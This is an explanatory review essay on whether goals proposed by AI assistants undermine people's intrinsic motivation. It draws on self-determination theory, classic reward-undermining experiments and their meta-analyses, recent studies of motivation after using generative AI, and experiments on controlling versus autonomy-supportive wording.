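# Whether AI-proposed goals crowd out people's intrinsic motivation

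## What intrinsic motivation is, and how a supplied goal could weaken it

Intrinsic motivation is the desire to do something because it is interesting or satisfying in itself. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have studied how outside influences such as rewards, orders and deadlines can reduce it. Researchers call this effect undermining or crowding out. A newer possible influence is a goal that an AI assistant proposes, whether or not the person asked for one.

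Ruth, a hypothetical user, plays the piano now and then for pleasure. In early January she describes her past year to an AI assistant and asks what she should aim for. The assistant proposes that she practise for 30 minutes on four evenings a week and play three complete pieces for friends by the end of June. This goal is AI-authored. It would be self-authored if Ruth had worked it out alone, and assigned if a piano teacher had set it for her.

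Ruth's goal arguably meets the SMART criteria, the usual checklist for a good goal, which require it to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. The list comes from management, and George Doran's 1981 version had "assignable" and "realistic" where later versions have "achievable" and "relevant". *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on AI-written New Year goals, treats SMART as a checklist for the form of a goal and not as a full account of why goals work. That seems right, since Ruth's goal could meet every criterion and still not interest her. It is harder to test whether the goal could also make her enjoy the piano less than she did in December.

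### From pressure to interest

Most research on this subject draws on self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. Ryan and Deci (2020), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, name three basic psychological needs. Autonomy is a sense of initiative and ownership in one's actions, competence is a sense of mastery and of being able to succeed and grow, and relatedness is a sense of belonging and connection. According to the theory, conditions that meet these needs strengthen intrinsic motivation, and conditions that frustrate them damage it. A goal from an AI assistant can have opposing effects, since a challenge of the right difficulty may strengthen a person's sense of competence while the way the assistant proposes it weakens their sense of autonomy.

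Some psychologists have objected that autonomy matters less in collectivist cultures. Ryan and Deci reply that cultures differ in how much they value autonomy but not in whether people need it. They cite a meta-analysis that found no difference between East Asian and North American samples in how much autonomy matters to well-being.

The theory also ranks people's reasons for acting from least to most autonomous. If Ruth practises because her partner complains about the cost of the piano, Ryan and Deci would call this external regulation. If she practises because she would feel ashamed to let the plan slip, it is introjected regulation, in which the pressure comes from inside her. She may instead practise because she believes music is worth the effort (identified regulation), or because it fits with everything else she cares about (integrated regulation). Her motivation is intrinsic only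 if she plays because she likes playing. If a person has no intention to act at all, because they lack confidence or any reason to, the theory calls this amotivation.

Ryan and Deci count pressure and guilt as controlled motivation, and conviction and interest as autonomous motivation. This differs from the distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic motivation, because conviction is autonomous but still extrinsic. If Ruth went from playing for fun to playing because she believes in it, her intrinsic motivation would fall, but she would still be acting autonomously. Most actions also have several motives at once, so a complete shift from one to another is unlikely.

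Guilt is the hardest of these to notice from outside. Deci, Ryan and Williams (1996) describe a student who worked hard without being coerced, but who did it out of duty and didn't feel she was doing it for herself. She would have seemed highly motivated in a study that measured only her hours at the desk.

### How a goal from outside can become one's own

Self-determination theory does not require a goal to originate in the person who pursues it. Ryan and Deci write that someone with no options can still feel autonomy if they willingly accept the value of what they are doing or take an interest in it. They also distinguish control, which means pressing people to behave or achieve, from structure, which includes setting clear expectations and goals. In their view, the best teaching combines plenty of structure with plenty of support for autonomy. A goal from an AI assistant could be structure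 in this sense.

Internalisation is the process by which a person comes to endorse a goal or rule that began outside them. *Facilitating Internalization* (Deci, Eghrari and colleagues, 1994) holds that people have an inborn tendency to do this with activities that are dull but important. The social setting influences whether this happens through introjection, in which the person obeys the rule out of guilt or pride without accepting it, or integration, in which the rule becomes part of what they value. Tax returns and physiotherapy exercises are good examples of dull but important activities. Ruth's piano playing is not, because she already liked it, and someone who acts from interest has less to gain from internalising a reason and more to lose. An assistant that proposes the same style of goal for both kinds of activity might therefore help with a tax return but weaken Ruth's interest in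 playing.

*Self determination theory & work motivation* (Gagne and Deci, 2005) describes how this harm could come about according to cognitive evaluation theory, an earlier part of self-determination theory. Tangible rewards, deadlines, surveillance and evaluation tend to make people feel less autonomous. People then start to see the cause of their actions as outside themselves, and their interest falls. Ruth played in December because she felt like it, but in February she plays because it is Tuesday and she has done only one of her four evenings.

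Two of the SMART criteria resemble items on that list. A time-bound goal has a deadline, and a measurable one invites evaluation, or surveillance if the assistant checks in each week. But a SMART goal that Ruth wrote herself would also have a deadline and a measurable target. If the form of the goal is what weakens motivation, it doesn't matter who wrote the goal, and an experiment that gives everyone SMART goals cannot detect the effect.

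Ryan and Deci distinguish feedback that people take as information, which tends to raise intrinsic motivation, from feedback that they take as pressure, which tends to lower it. Ruth might take the assistant's proposal as information that three pieces by June is within her reach, or as a demand. The theory predicts opposite results in the two cases, so it is hard to refute unless researchers also measure how people took the goal.

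### Psychological ownership and self-concordance

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is one's own, whether or not one legally owns it. In *The State of Psychological Ownership*, Pierce, Kostova and Dirks apply the idea to immaterial things as well as objects, and trace the feeling to motives such as the wish to be effective and to express an identity. In their theory, people can develop the feeling by investing themselves in the thing, coming to know it closely, or controlling it.

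Ruth's goal bypasses much of this. She did invest something when she described her year, but the assistant turned her description into an aim and chose the piano over a dozen other candidates. She has only read the goal, and could not explain why it includes four evenings instead of three. She did not help word it. Chi and colleagues compare the loss to the IKEA effect, the finding that people put a higher value on things they have assembled themselves. On this view, the work of putting a goal into words may build an attachment that the finished text cannot. These routes all remain open, though. Ruth can strike out the concert for friends, which restores some control, and a few months of playing would teach her more about the goal than any drafting session.

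*A functional analysis of personal autonomy* (Zhang, Sankaran and Aarts, 2023) divides control into deciding what to do, when to act and how. In its experiments, another person or an AI agent could take these decisions away. Losing any one of them lowered people's sense of agency and, in organisational settings, their motivation to pursue the goal. Whether a human or an AI imposed the restriction made a negligible difference. Ruth's goal settles all three decisions for her, but she is free to ignore it, which makes it much milder than a restriction.

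A related idea concerns the fit between a goal and a person. Sheldon and Elliot (1999), in *Goal striving, need satisfaction, and longitudinal well-being*, define the self-concordance of a goal as its consistency with the person's developing interests and core values. They argue that people put more sustained effort into self-concordant goals and so reach them more often. To measure it they asked 169 American students to list ten things they were typically trying to do, and to rate four reasons for pursuing each one from 1 (not at all for this reason) to 9 (completely for this reason). The reasons match the range above: somebody else wants it or the situation demands it (external), guilt, shame or anxiety (introjected), belief in the goal's importance (identified), and enjoyment (intrinsic). The score is a subtraction:

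self-concordance = (identified + intrinsic) − (external + introjected)

The score runs from −16 to +16. If Ruth gives her goal 7 for belief, 5 for enjoyment, 3 for outside demands and 6 for guilt, her score is (7 + 5) − (3 + 6) = 3. This is a little under the students' average of 3.89, with a standard deviation of 3.47, as listed in the World Database of Happiness entry *Study Sheldon & Elliot (1999)*.

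The subtraction can give people with very different motives the same score. Someone who barely cares about a goal and feels no pressure to pursue it might answer 3, 2, 1 and 1, and would also score 3. Partly for this reason, many researchers now score the two halves separately. Sezer, Riddell and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Motives, Approach/Avoidance Appraisals, Psychological Needs, and Well-Being*, pooled the studies in 77 articles and found that people with stronger autonomous motives tended to make more progress towards their goals, while controlled motives had no correlation with progress. Most of that evidence is correlational, and most of the participants were pursuing goals they had set themselves. It therefore supports the view that a person's reasons for pursuing a goal matter, but doesn't show what happens to those reasons when someone else supplies the goal.

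### Interest, ownership, commitment and action

People can mean at least four things when they say a goal "motivates" someone, and an effect on one is weak evidence of an effect on another.

Crowding out concerns people's interest in the activity itself. Researchers measure this interest with questionnaires about enjoyment, or by watching what people do when nothing obliges them to continue. In the standard version of this free-choice test, the experimenter announces that the task is over, leaves the participant alone with it and other pastimes, such as magazines, and records how long the participant spends on the task. The test doesn't rely on people's reports of enjoyment, which may reflect what they think the experimenter wants to hear. However, a participant may carry on out of guilt, or irritation at an unfinished puzzle, rather than interest.

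Ownership and commitment are measured with questionnaires. Chi and colleagues measured ownership with four statements, including "I feel like these are *my* goals", which people rated from 1 to 7. They measured commitment with the statement "I am strongly committed to achieving this goal". Commitment is a person's determination to reach a goal for any reason, so an employee who is motivated by fear can be highly committed. Another of their statements, that the goal "reflects what I truly want", is closer to the kinds of motivation that self-determination theory describes, but it measures conviction more than enjoyment.

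Chi and colleagues measured action by asking people, two weeks after the first session, whether they had taken at least one concrete step towards each goal, and asking those who said yes to describe it. One step is a fairly low bar, and the measure relies on people's own reports.

People can pursue an activity without any interest in it. Sezer and colleagues give the example of the tennis player Andre Agassi, whose father started him on the game at age two and demanded perfection. Agassi reached the top of the world rankings in 1995 but reported feeling empty.

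To compare results across such different measures, researchers often convert them to Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread (the standard deviation) of scores within the groups. In the experiment by Chi and colleagues, people who wrote their own goals averaged 6.22 on the ownership scale, with a standard deviation of 0.86. People who received goals from an AI averaged 4.19, with a standard deviation of 1.90. For groups of about equal size, the combined standard deviation is √((0.86² + 1.90²) / 2), or about 1.47. Dividing the difference in averages, 2.03, by 1.47 gives a *d* of 1.38. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so this is a very large effect.

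A large *d* still describes only a difference between averages. The spread of answers among people with AI-written goals was more than twice that in the other group, on a scale only six points wide, so some of them must have felt that the goals were very much their own. This is what one would expect if people can internalise a goal they did not write. *d* also depends on the spread within groups, so the same gap in points gives a larger *d* when people answer alike.

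### Three claims that need different experiments

The worry about Ruth contains three separate claims. Each could be true while the next is false.

| Claim | Groups to compare | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied goals motivate less than self-authored ones | People who receive a goal, and people who write their own | Ownership, commitment and action |
| Supplied goals leave interest lower than no goal would | People who receive a goal, and people who do the same activity without one | Interest in an activity that they liked beforehand |
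| The loss lasts after the AI is gone | People who had a goal from an AI, and people who never did, both now working without AI | Interest, some time after the AI has gone |

The simplest comparison is between supplied and self-authored goals, but an AI's goals usually differ from a person's own in content as well as origin. A gap in motivation might therefore reflect blander or less fitting goals and have little to do with who wrote them. One remedy is to give each recipient a goal that another participant wrote, which keeps the content the same across the two groups, though not the fit to the person. To attribute a loss of motivation to AI in particular, researchers also need a group whose goals come from a human adviser.

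In the strict sense, crowding out means that a supplied goal lowers people's interest in an activity, and testing for it requires a comparison group with no goal. Suppose that interest in the piano averages 4 out of 7 among people with no goal, 5 among those with a supplied goal and 6 among those who wrote their own. The supplied goal has raised interest, though by less than a self-written one. Without the no-goal group, a researcher would see only the difference between 6 and 5 and might report harm. Chi and colleagues compared two groups that both had goals and did not measure interest, so their experiment is evidence about the first claim in the table but cannot settle the second, which is about interest. The choice of activity also matters, because people who find a task tedious from the start have no interest to lose.

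To test whether a loss of motivation lasts, researchers have to remove the AI and its goal before measuring, not just wait. If Ruth still has the assistant's goal pinned above the piano in March, a low score then shows that the goal is still affecting her, but not whether her old pleasure would return if she threw it away. Even after the removal, a fall in practice could mean that Ruth has lost interest or just that she misses the weekly reminders. To tell these apart, researchers need another group that gets the same reminders and loses them on the same day, but never had a goal from the AI.

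## Direct tests of interest: rewards, and then AI help

Psychologists have tested for crowding out in the strict sense since 1971, mostly with money and prizes. They reward some people for an activity they already enjoy, withdraw the reward, and then compare their interest with that of others who did the activity without a reward. More recently, a few teams have run similar experiments with AI assistants. These assistants help with a task but do not propose a goal, so the results apply only indirectly to Ruth's case.

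### The first reward experiments

In the 1960s most researchers expected rewards and interest to add together. Someone who liked puzzles and was paid to do them would do more of them while the money lasted, then gradually return to their old level. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes the origins of doubts about this view. In primate studies around 1950, rewards had sometimes disrupted spontaneous activity instead of increasing it. In 1968 Richard de Charms argued that people want to feel like the origin of their actions, not like a pawn, and speculated that rewards could weaken this feeling. Edward Deci, then a doctoral student, predicted that, contrary to the standard view, interest would fall below its starting level once the money stopped.

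In Deci's first experiment, published in 1971, 24 participants worked on Soma puzzles in three sessions on different days. In these puzzles, people fit three-dimensional pieces together to match a picture. The first and third sessions each included an eight-minute break, during which Deci secretly measured how long participants chose to keep working on the puzzles. In the second session, one group earned $1 for every puzzle they solved. In the third, the experimenter told that group that the budget had run out. From the first break to the second, the paid group's puzzle time fell relative to the unpaid group's. The difference was only marginally significant, which means that chance alone would produce one as large more often than the usual limit of one time in twenty.

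In the second experiment, at a college newspaper, Deci paid one team of four headline writers 50 cents a headline for three weeks and paid another team of four nothing extra. Afterwards the unpaid team kept getting faster, while the paid team barely improved. Deci took speed as a sign of interest. That is questionable, because a writer who enjoys headlines may linger over them. The third experiment used puzzles again, with praise as the reward. Interest declined over the sessions among people who heard no praise and held steady among those who did.

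Ryan and colleagues concede that these samples were small and that the groups differed in interest from the start. Calder criticised Deci's methods in *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation* (1975), four years after the first results.

Better evidence came from an experiment at a nursery school. In *Undermining children's intrinsic interest with extrinsic reward* (1973), Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett chose 51 children aged three to five who had shown an interest in drawing with felt-tip pens. An adult promised some children a "Good Player" certificate if they would draw. Others drew first and then received the same certificate as a surprise. The rest drew and got nothing. A week or two later, the pens were available again during free play in the classroom, and observers recorded who used them. Children who had drawn for the promised certificate spent 8.6% of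 their time with the pens, compared with 18.1% for those who had received the surprise certificate and 16.7% for those who had received nothing.

The surprise group makes this experiment persuasive. Those children also won a certificate and had no prospect of another, yet they kept drawing, so neither the prize nor its later absence explains the loss of interest. The groups differed in what the children thought they were drawing for. Lepper and colleagues called this effect overjustification. A child who draws both for fun and for a certificate may look back and conclude that the certificate was the reason. Deci's explanation is that rewards make people feel controlled. Both explanations fit the nursery school results, but they differ over a goal that an assistant proposes very gently. Such a goal might give Ruth a second reason to play, and so trigger overjustification, without making her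 feel controlled.

### Which rewards do harm

By the 1990s there were enough experiments to pool. Judy Cameron and David Pierce's *Reinforcement, Reward, and Intrinsic Motivation* (1994) combined 96 of them and concluded that rewards do not generally reduce intrinsic motivation. The one exception was a minimal fall when people expected a tangible reward simply for doing a task. In 1999, Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments and reported that a much wider range of rewards did harm. Their results, in Cohen's *d*, were as follows:

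| Kind of reward | Later time spent on the activity | Interest that people reported |
|---|---|---|
| Tangible, for taking part | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Tangible, for finishing a task | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Tangible, for doing well | −0.28 | No clear change |
| Praise | +0.33 | +0.31 |

Much of the disagreement comes from decisions about which experiments to average together. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) call Cameron and Pierce's 1994 analysis seriously flawed, partly because it mixed interesting tasks with dull ones. For example, if rewards changed interest by −0.4 in the three quarters of experiments that used an interesting task, and by +0.2 in the quarter that used a dull one, the average would be 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.2 = −0.25, which is wrong for both kinds of task. Deci, Koestner and Ryan also argue that Cameron and Pierce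 put some experiments in the wrong category of reward.

Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce replied in 2001 with an analysis of 145 experiments. This time they separated dull tasks from interesting ones, and they too found that tangible, expected rewards could lower interest in enjoyable activities. The two groups still disagreed about rewards for doing well. Deci and his co-authors had treated these as one category, but Cameron and her colleagues divided them by what people had to achieve, such as passing a set score or beating others. They concluded that rewards closely tied to performance left interest unchanged or raised it.

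The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Both accept that praise tends to help intrinsic motivation, and that a tangible reward tends to hurt it when people expect the reward merely for doing something they enjoy. They disagree about rewards for reaching a standard, which matters here because a goal is a standard.

A fall in interest may affect the quality of work more than its quantity. Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, pooled 40 years of research and found that interest predicted performance whether or not people also had an incentive. Interest predicted quality better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted quantity. These are mostly correlations, but they suggest that Ruth could log as many practice sessions as before while her playing got worse.

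### How far a proposed goal resembles a reward

Like the promised certificate, Ruth's goal gives her a reason to play other than enjoyment, and she knows about it before she plays. If she practises all spring, she may later conclude that she did so because of the goal. The goal also makes it possible to fail, since an evening without practice now counts as missed.

Crowding out can happen without money or a prize. In an experiment that Lepper and Greene published in 1975, children who expected an adult to watch them became less interested in the activity. An assistant's weekly check-ins might have a similar effect. But rewards do little harm when people hardly notice them, so a goal that someone reads once and soon forgets probably does little harm too.

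The differences are just as important. Nobody will pay Ruth for meeting the goal or withhold anything if she misses it. A certificate is separate from drawing, whereas playing for friends may be part of what she likes about music. If she takes the proposal as information rather than a demand, which may depend on the assistant's wording, it is closer to praise, which tends to raise interest.

It would therefore be a mistake to apply the −0.36 effect of rewards for finishing a task to goals from an AI. The reward experiments make it plausible that a goal could crowd out intrinsic motivation, but they don't measure how large that effect would be.

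### Working with AI, and then alone

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) come closest to this before-and-after design with AI in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*. They ran four online experiments in which 3,562 people did ordinary office tasks, such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a subordinate's performance review (Braun, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, 2025). Some participants used ChatGPT for a first task and then did a different one alone, while others did both alone. After each task, participants rated their sense of control, motivation and boredom, and independent judges scored the work (Dataconomy, *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring*, 2025).

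AI improved people's work on the first task. Their performance reviews were longer and more analytical, and their emails were warmer. On the second task, people who had used AI did no better than those who had not, and in some cases did slightly worse.

The researchers report the psychological results in *Research: Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated*, a summary for managers that the American Association for Physician Leadership republished from *Harvard Business Review*. When people went from working with AI to working alone, their intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11% across the experiments and their boredom rose by an average of 20%. People who worked alone throughout stayed fairly steady.

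Those percentages could reflect either a return to normal interest or a fall below it. Suppose people normally rate their interest in office work at 5 out of 7. If working with AI was unusually pleasant, they might have rated the first task 5.6 and the second 5, a drop of about 11% that only takes them back to normal. If they instead went from 5 to 4.45, the AI left them less interested than they would otherwise have been. Telling these apart requires comparing the two groups' ratings of the second task, because the average drop within one group is about the same in both cases.

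People felt less in control while they worked with AI and more in control once they were alone again. Cognitive evaluation theory predicts that interest will rise with control, but interest fell. The researchers attribute this to AI taking over the demanding parts of a task, which are often the stimulating ones, so that solo work then seems duller by contrast. That explanation doesn't quite work, because removing the stimulating parts should have made the first task duller than the second. Writing an email unaided may simply feel slow to someone who has just watched ChatGPT produce one in seconds.

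The AI in Wu and colleagues' experiments also didn't propose goals. The experimenters decided what everyone should write, and the AI helped them write it. For Ruth, the equivalent would be an assistant that played half of each piece for her and then left her to accompany a choir by herself. Since the second task always differed from the first, the experiments measured how AI help affects people's interest in the next task, not in the task the AI helped with.

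### Students who saw no loss of interest

Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, found no such fall among 117 university students. The students spent two hours reading sources and writing an essay in English, their second language, about education in 2035, then had an hour to revise it. The researchers randomly assigned them to revise with GPT-4, a human expert in academic writing, software that checked their writing, or no extra help. The AI could give advice but not write the essay for them, so it was somewhat more like Ruth's assistant than the AI in the office experiments was.

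Afterwards the students rated their interest and enjoyment on a questionnaire. Those with no extra help had the lowest average, 3.29, compared with 3.51 for those with AI, 3.59 for those with the human expert and 3.60 for those with the checking software. The differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.358).

This is weak evidence that AI help is harmless, because each group had only 24 to 35 students with motivation scores. The AI group scored higher than the unaided group by a *d* of about 0.34, but the plausible range runs from about −0.17 to 0.84. In the reward experiments, tangible rewards for taking part lowered reported interest by only 0.15, and a study would need about 700 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small. The students also rated their interest only once, just after working with the AI, so this design would miss a loss that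 appears only when people have to do without it, as in the office experiments.

Fan and colleagues did find that essays improved by about two points more with AI than with any other kind of support, but the students who used it learned no more about the subject. Computer logs showed them switching between ChatGPT and their drafts, while students with a human expert more often went back to the reading. Fan and colleagues worry that this is "metacognitive laziness", in which people leave the planning and checking of their work to a tool.

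That phrase is better known than the null result. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026), a review, states that handing such planning and checking to AI can stunt intrinsic motivation. Its source for this claim is evidently the study by Fan and colleagues, which measured intrinsic motivation and found no difference.

### Giving up once the AI has gone

No exact replication of the office experiments has settled the conflict, but Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested a related prediction by observing people's behavior. They recruited 1,222 Americans for three experiments. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which would give them the answer if they asked. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and the group faced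 three more problems alone. Another group solved all 15 unaided. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so everyone could skip problems without penalty. The second experiment repeated this with improvements, and the third used reading comprehension. The results for the last three problems in each experiment are below.

| Experiment | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever using AI | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever using AI |
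|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 20% | 11% | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, improved version | 10% | 7% | 71% | 77% |
| Reading | 8% | 1% | 76% | 89% |

In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with an AI could pass this test without being able to do fractions. The remaining AI group may therefore have been weaker at mathematics from the start. The second experiment used an unaided pretest instead, and the difference in skipping was smaller and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.239). In the reading experiment it was significant again. The drop in correct answers appeared in all three experiments, so the evidence for worse performance is stronger than the evidence for giving up.

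How people used the AI may matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later skipped 13% of problems. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarification skipped 5%, slightly less than the people who never had an AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who wanted only the answers may already have cared less about fractions.

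The skip button is the nearest thing in this research to Deci's eight-minute break because it records behaviour rather than opinions, but it is a poorer measure of interest. Someone who has just let an AI do 12 fraction problems has had less practice and will probably find the thirteenth harder, which is a good reason to skip it even if they like fractions. Liu and colleagues nevertheless treat skipping as a sign of motivation that does not depend on ability. They also tested people within minutes of removing the AI, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

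Other studies disagree, partly because they measure different things. Mei, Brewis and colleagues (2025), in *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity*, report that AI improved performance in creative writing but made the experience worse. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that workers are less satisfied and produce poorer work when they play only a passive part in the early creative stages. Results in education are often more positive. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*, a meta-analysis, describes an eight-week study in which Duolingo and related AI tools made Chinese language learners more motivated by increasing their sense of control and reducing their anxiety. But a tool that helps people practise may well affect interest differently from one that does the work for them, and motivation to learn a language can include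 wanting to pass an exam as well as interest in the language.

Early enthusiasm may also fade. In a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang with 444 professionals, access to ChatGPT raised job satisfaction, but the effect had disappeared two weeks later. Most experiments on AI and interest last less than a day, which is too short to detect a later rise or fall.

### When only the label changes

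In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands to rate three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but half the participants, chosen at random, read that AI-powered marketing software had written them, and the other half read that a marketing professional had. Participants rated how meaningful they found the task from 1 to 7, both before and after doing it. At the end they could offer a slogan of their own.

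The AI label had a very small effect on meaning. Across both countries, it lowered ratings by an extra 0.087 points, or 0.07 standard deviations, and the effect was not significant in either country alone. Ratings in the Netherlands fell by 0.47 points even among people who thought a professional had written the slogans, so judging slogans evidently made the task less meaningful to people than being told that AI had written them did.

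The effect on what people did was larger. About 26% of all participants offered a slogan, and the AI label reduced this by 3.4 percentage points, or 13% of the average. Almost all the reduction came from the Netherlands, where it was between 4 and 5 points, compared with less than 1 point in the United States. The difference between the countries could be due to chance. Offering a slogan is voluntary, so it is a little like the free-choice test, but people might hold back either because they have lost interest or because they assume the software has better ideas.

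For Ruth, this suggests that the same piano goal might appeal slightly less if she knew an AI had proposed it. However, the slogans were not goals, and nobody asked the participants to act on them. Abel and Johnson (2025) also found evidence in the opposite direction. They gave 654 Americans the same short story, written by GPT-4, and told some of them that the author was human. Those who believed ChatGPT wrote it rated it lower but later transcribed about 19% more words in a one-minute typing task. As Nikolova and colleagues point out, that figure covers only the people who chose to work for the story's ending, and typing out someone else's words is a different kind of effort from thinking up a slogan.

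## Controlling language, from classroom instructions to chatbots

Unlike rewards or help from AI, wording changes neither an activity nor what people get out of it. Ruth's assistant could present the same four evenings of practice as an order or a suggestion, and self-determination theory predicts that the order would damage her interest more. Psychologists have tested this prediction on schoolchildren and students since the 1980s, and more recently on people talking to chatbots.

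### One request in three wordings

Wording is controlling when it pressures a person to do something, as "you must" and "you should" do. Autonomy support means taking the person's perspective, giving reasons, offering a real choice and avoiding pressure. Neutral wording neither pressures the person nor actively supports their autonomy.

| Wording | What the assistant could write to Ruth |
|---|---|
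| Controlling | "You must practise for 30 minutes on four evenings a week." |
| Neutral | "The plan is 30 minutes of practice on four evenings a week." |
| Supportive | "You said you forget pieces between sessions, so you could try 30 minutes on four evenings a week, or fewer if that starts to feel like a chore." |

All three sentences propose the same plan, so they differ little in directiveness, which is how far a reply tells the person what to do. Besides having a different tone, the supportive sentence refers to something Ruth said, gives a reason, admits that practice may get tedious and lets her choose a smaller plan. If Ruth enjoyed her practice more after reading it, nobody could tell which of these differences had helped. Many experiments on wording have the same problem.

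The choice also has to be real. If Ruth picks two evenings and the assistant still reminds her on all four, the offer was polite but gave her no control over the reminders.

### Painting with limits

Koestner, Ryan and colleagues (1984), in *Setting limits on children's behavior*, asked whether adults can restrict what children do without spoiling the activity for them. They had 44 first- and second-grade children paint. Some children were given limits in a controlling style, some were given limits in an informational style, and the rest had no limits. The researchers predicted that controlling limits would reduce the children's intrinsic motivation, enjoyment, creativity and painting quality, and that informational limits would not. The results largely supported both predictions.

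Because some children had no limits at all, this experiment can test for crowding out in the strict sense, which most research on wording cannot. It is better evidence that controlling limits do harm than that informational limits are safe, because with about 15 children in each group, it could reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 1 or larger. Typical rewards in Deci's meta-analysis had a harmful effect about a third that size, and the experiment could have missed equal harm from informational limits.

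A limit also differs from Ruth's goal because it rules out some ways of painting but leaves the child to decide what to paint, while her goal supplies the aim.

### Separating the wording from the goal

A gently worded goal can still be a poor one. *Motivating learning, performance, and persistence* (2004), by Maarten Vansteenkiste and colleagues, reports three field experiments that varied the wording and content of goals separately. High school and college students studied a text or learned physical exercises. The researchers linked this work to either intrinsic goals (community, personal growth or health) or extrinsic ones (money or image), and presented each kind in either a supportive or a controlling way.

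Both the goal and the way it was presented mattered, and the two had what the researchers call a synergistic effect. For example, if switching the goal from money to personal growth and switching from controlling to supportive wording each raised a test score by one point on its own, a student who got both would gain more than two points.

Ruth might play for friends to feel close to them or to show off, and the assistant's proposal might stress either reason. These experiments suggest that supportive wording would help more if the proposal stressed closeness. But they measured learning, performance and persistence, not enjoyment.

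### What a choice adds

Researchers have studied choice more than any other part of autonomy support. Across 41 studies from 1974 to 2004, people who had a choice about a task were more intrinsically motivated than people who had none, with an average *d* of 0.30 or 0.36 depending on the statistical model. The effect was about the same whether researchers watched what people did in their free time or asked them how they felt. It was about twice as large in published studies as in unpublished ones (0.41 against 0.20), which suggests that some weak results were never published. Correcting for the missing studies lowers the average to between 0.21 and 0.24.

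Motivation rose most when people made two to four choices (0.61), compared with a single choice (0.21) or five or more (0.32). Trivial choices, such as the music in an aerobics class, helped more (0.59) than choices between whole activities (0.16). The benefit disappeared (−0.01) if people also received a reward unrelated to the choice. These figures compare different studies, so something other than the choices may explain the differences. They do suggest that letting Ruth decide which piece to start with could motivate her more than the choice's practical importance implies.

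Two of the experiments gave people goals. In 1988, Abrahams asked adults to solve a word maze and either let them choose a target score or assigned them one. The assigned targets matched those other participants had chosen, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain the results. Afterwards, the people who had chosen their target spent more of their free time on the maze (*d* = 0.90 in the first experiment, with 48 people, and 0.51 in the second, with 42). These comparisons leave out Abrahams's groups with no target, so they cannot show whether an assigned target crowds out interest.

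Who makes the choice can also matter. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported in 1999 that white American children spent much longer on anagrams they had picked themselves than on ones picked by an experimenter or their mother. Asian American children also spent longer on their own choice than on the experimenter's (*d* = 1.15), but they spent longest when they believed their mother had chosen (*d* = 1.06 over their own choice). Each comparison involved only about 35 children, and effects this large usually shrink when studies are repeated. Still, the pattern fits Ryan and Deci's view that people can act autonomously on someone else's decision if they accept it. We don't know whether Ruth would treat an AI assistant more like the mother or more like the experimenter.

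An AI assistant usually recommends an option and seldom takes the choice away. Only one of the 41 studies compared a free choice with a recommendation. In 1984, Courtney let 80 adults choose one of three activities, and gave some of them reasons or incentives to pick a particular one. Those who chose without steering reported slightly *less* interest (*d* = −0.21). This gives no sign that a recommendation reduces interest, but it settles very little, because in a study of this size the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.65 to 0.23.

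### More autonomy, but no more interest

St. Germain, McKay and colleagues (2025) ran a larger and more careful test of wording in *Autonomy-supportive instructional language does not enhance skill acquisition*. They registered their predictions and main analysis in advance. The 156 students they recruited learned to stack 12 cups into three pyramids and take them down as fast as possible. Each student had 30 practice attempts and heard a recording before the 1st, 11th and 21st.

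The controlling recording told students that their job was to learn cup stacking and do it as quickly as possible. It then told them to "do what I tell you to do." The supportive recording asked whether this sounded like something they might want to try, suggested that they "consider a goal to complete it as quickly as possible", and mentioned that most people feel unsure at first. Both recordings described the same cup arrangement and stacking order. The experiment therefore gave students the same goal in two wordings, which makes it similar to Ruth's case.

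Students who heard the supportive recording felt slightly more autonomous (*d* = 0.27, *p* = 0.05). The autonomy questionnaire included the statement "I feel I am pursuing goals that are my own", so it partly measured ownership. The two groups did not differ in how interesting and enjoyable they found the task (*p* = 0.743) or how competent they felt. The next day, the supportive group averaged 9.86 seconds and the controlling group 10.04, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

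This fits poorly with the theory that interest rises with autonomy. Perhaps the increase in autonomy was too small to matter. The students also saw their time after every practice attempt, and getting faster may have been satisfying however rude the voice was. The result for skill is less conclusive than the paper's title implies, since the data rule out only benefits larger than about 0.43. Because no group heard neutral instructions during practice, the experiment can't show whether the supportive recording raised felt autonomy or the controlling one lowered it.

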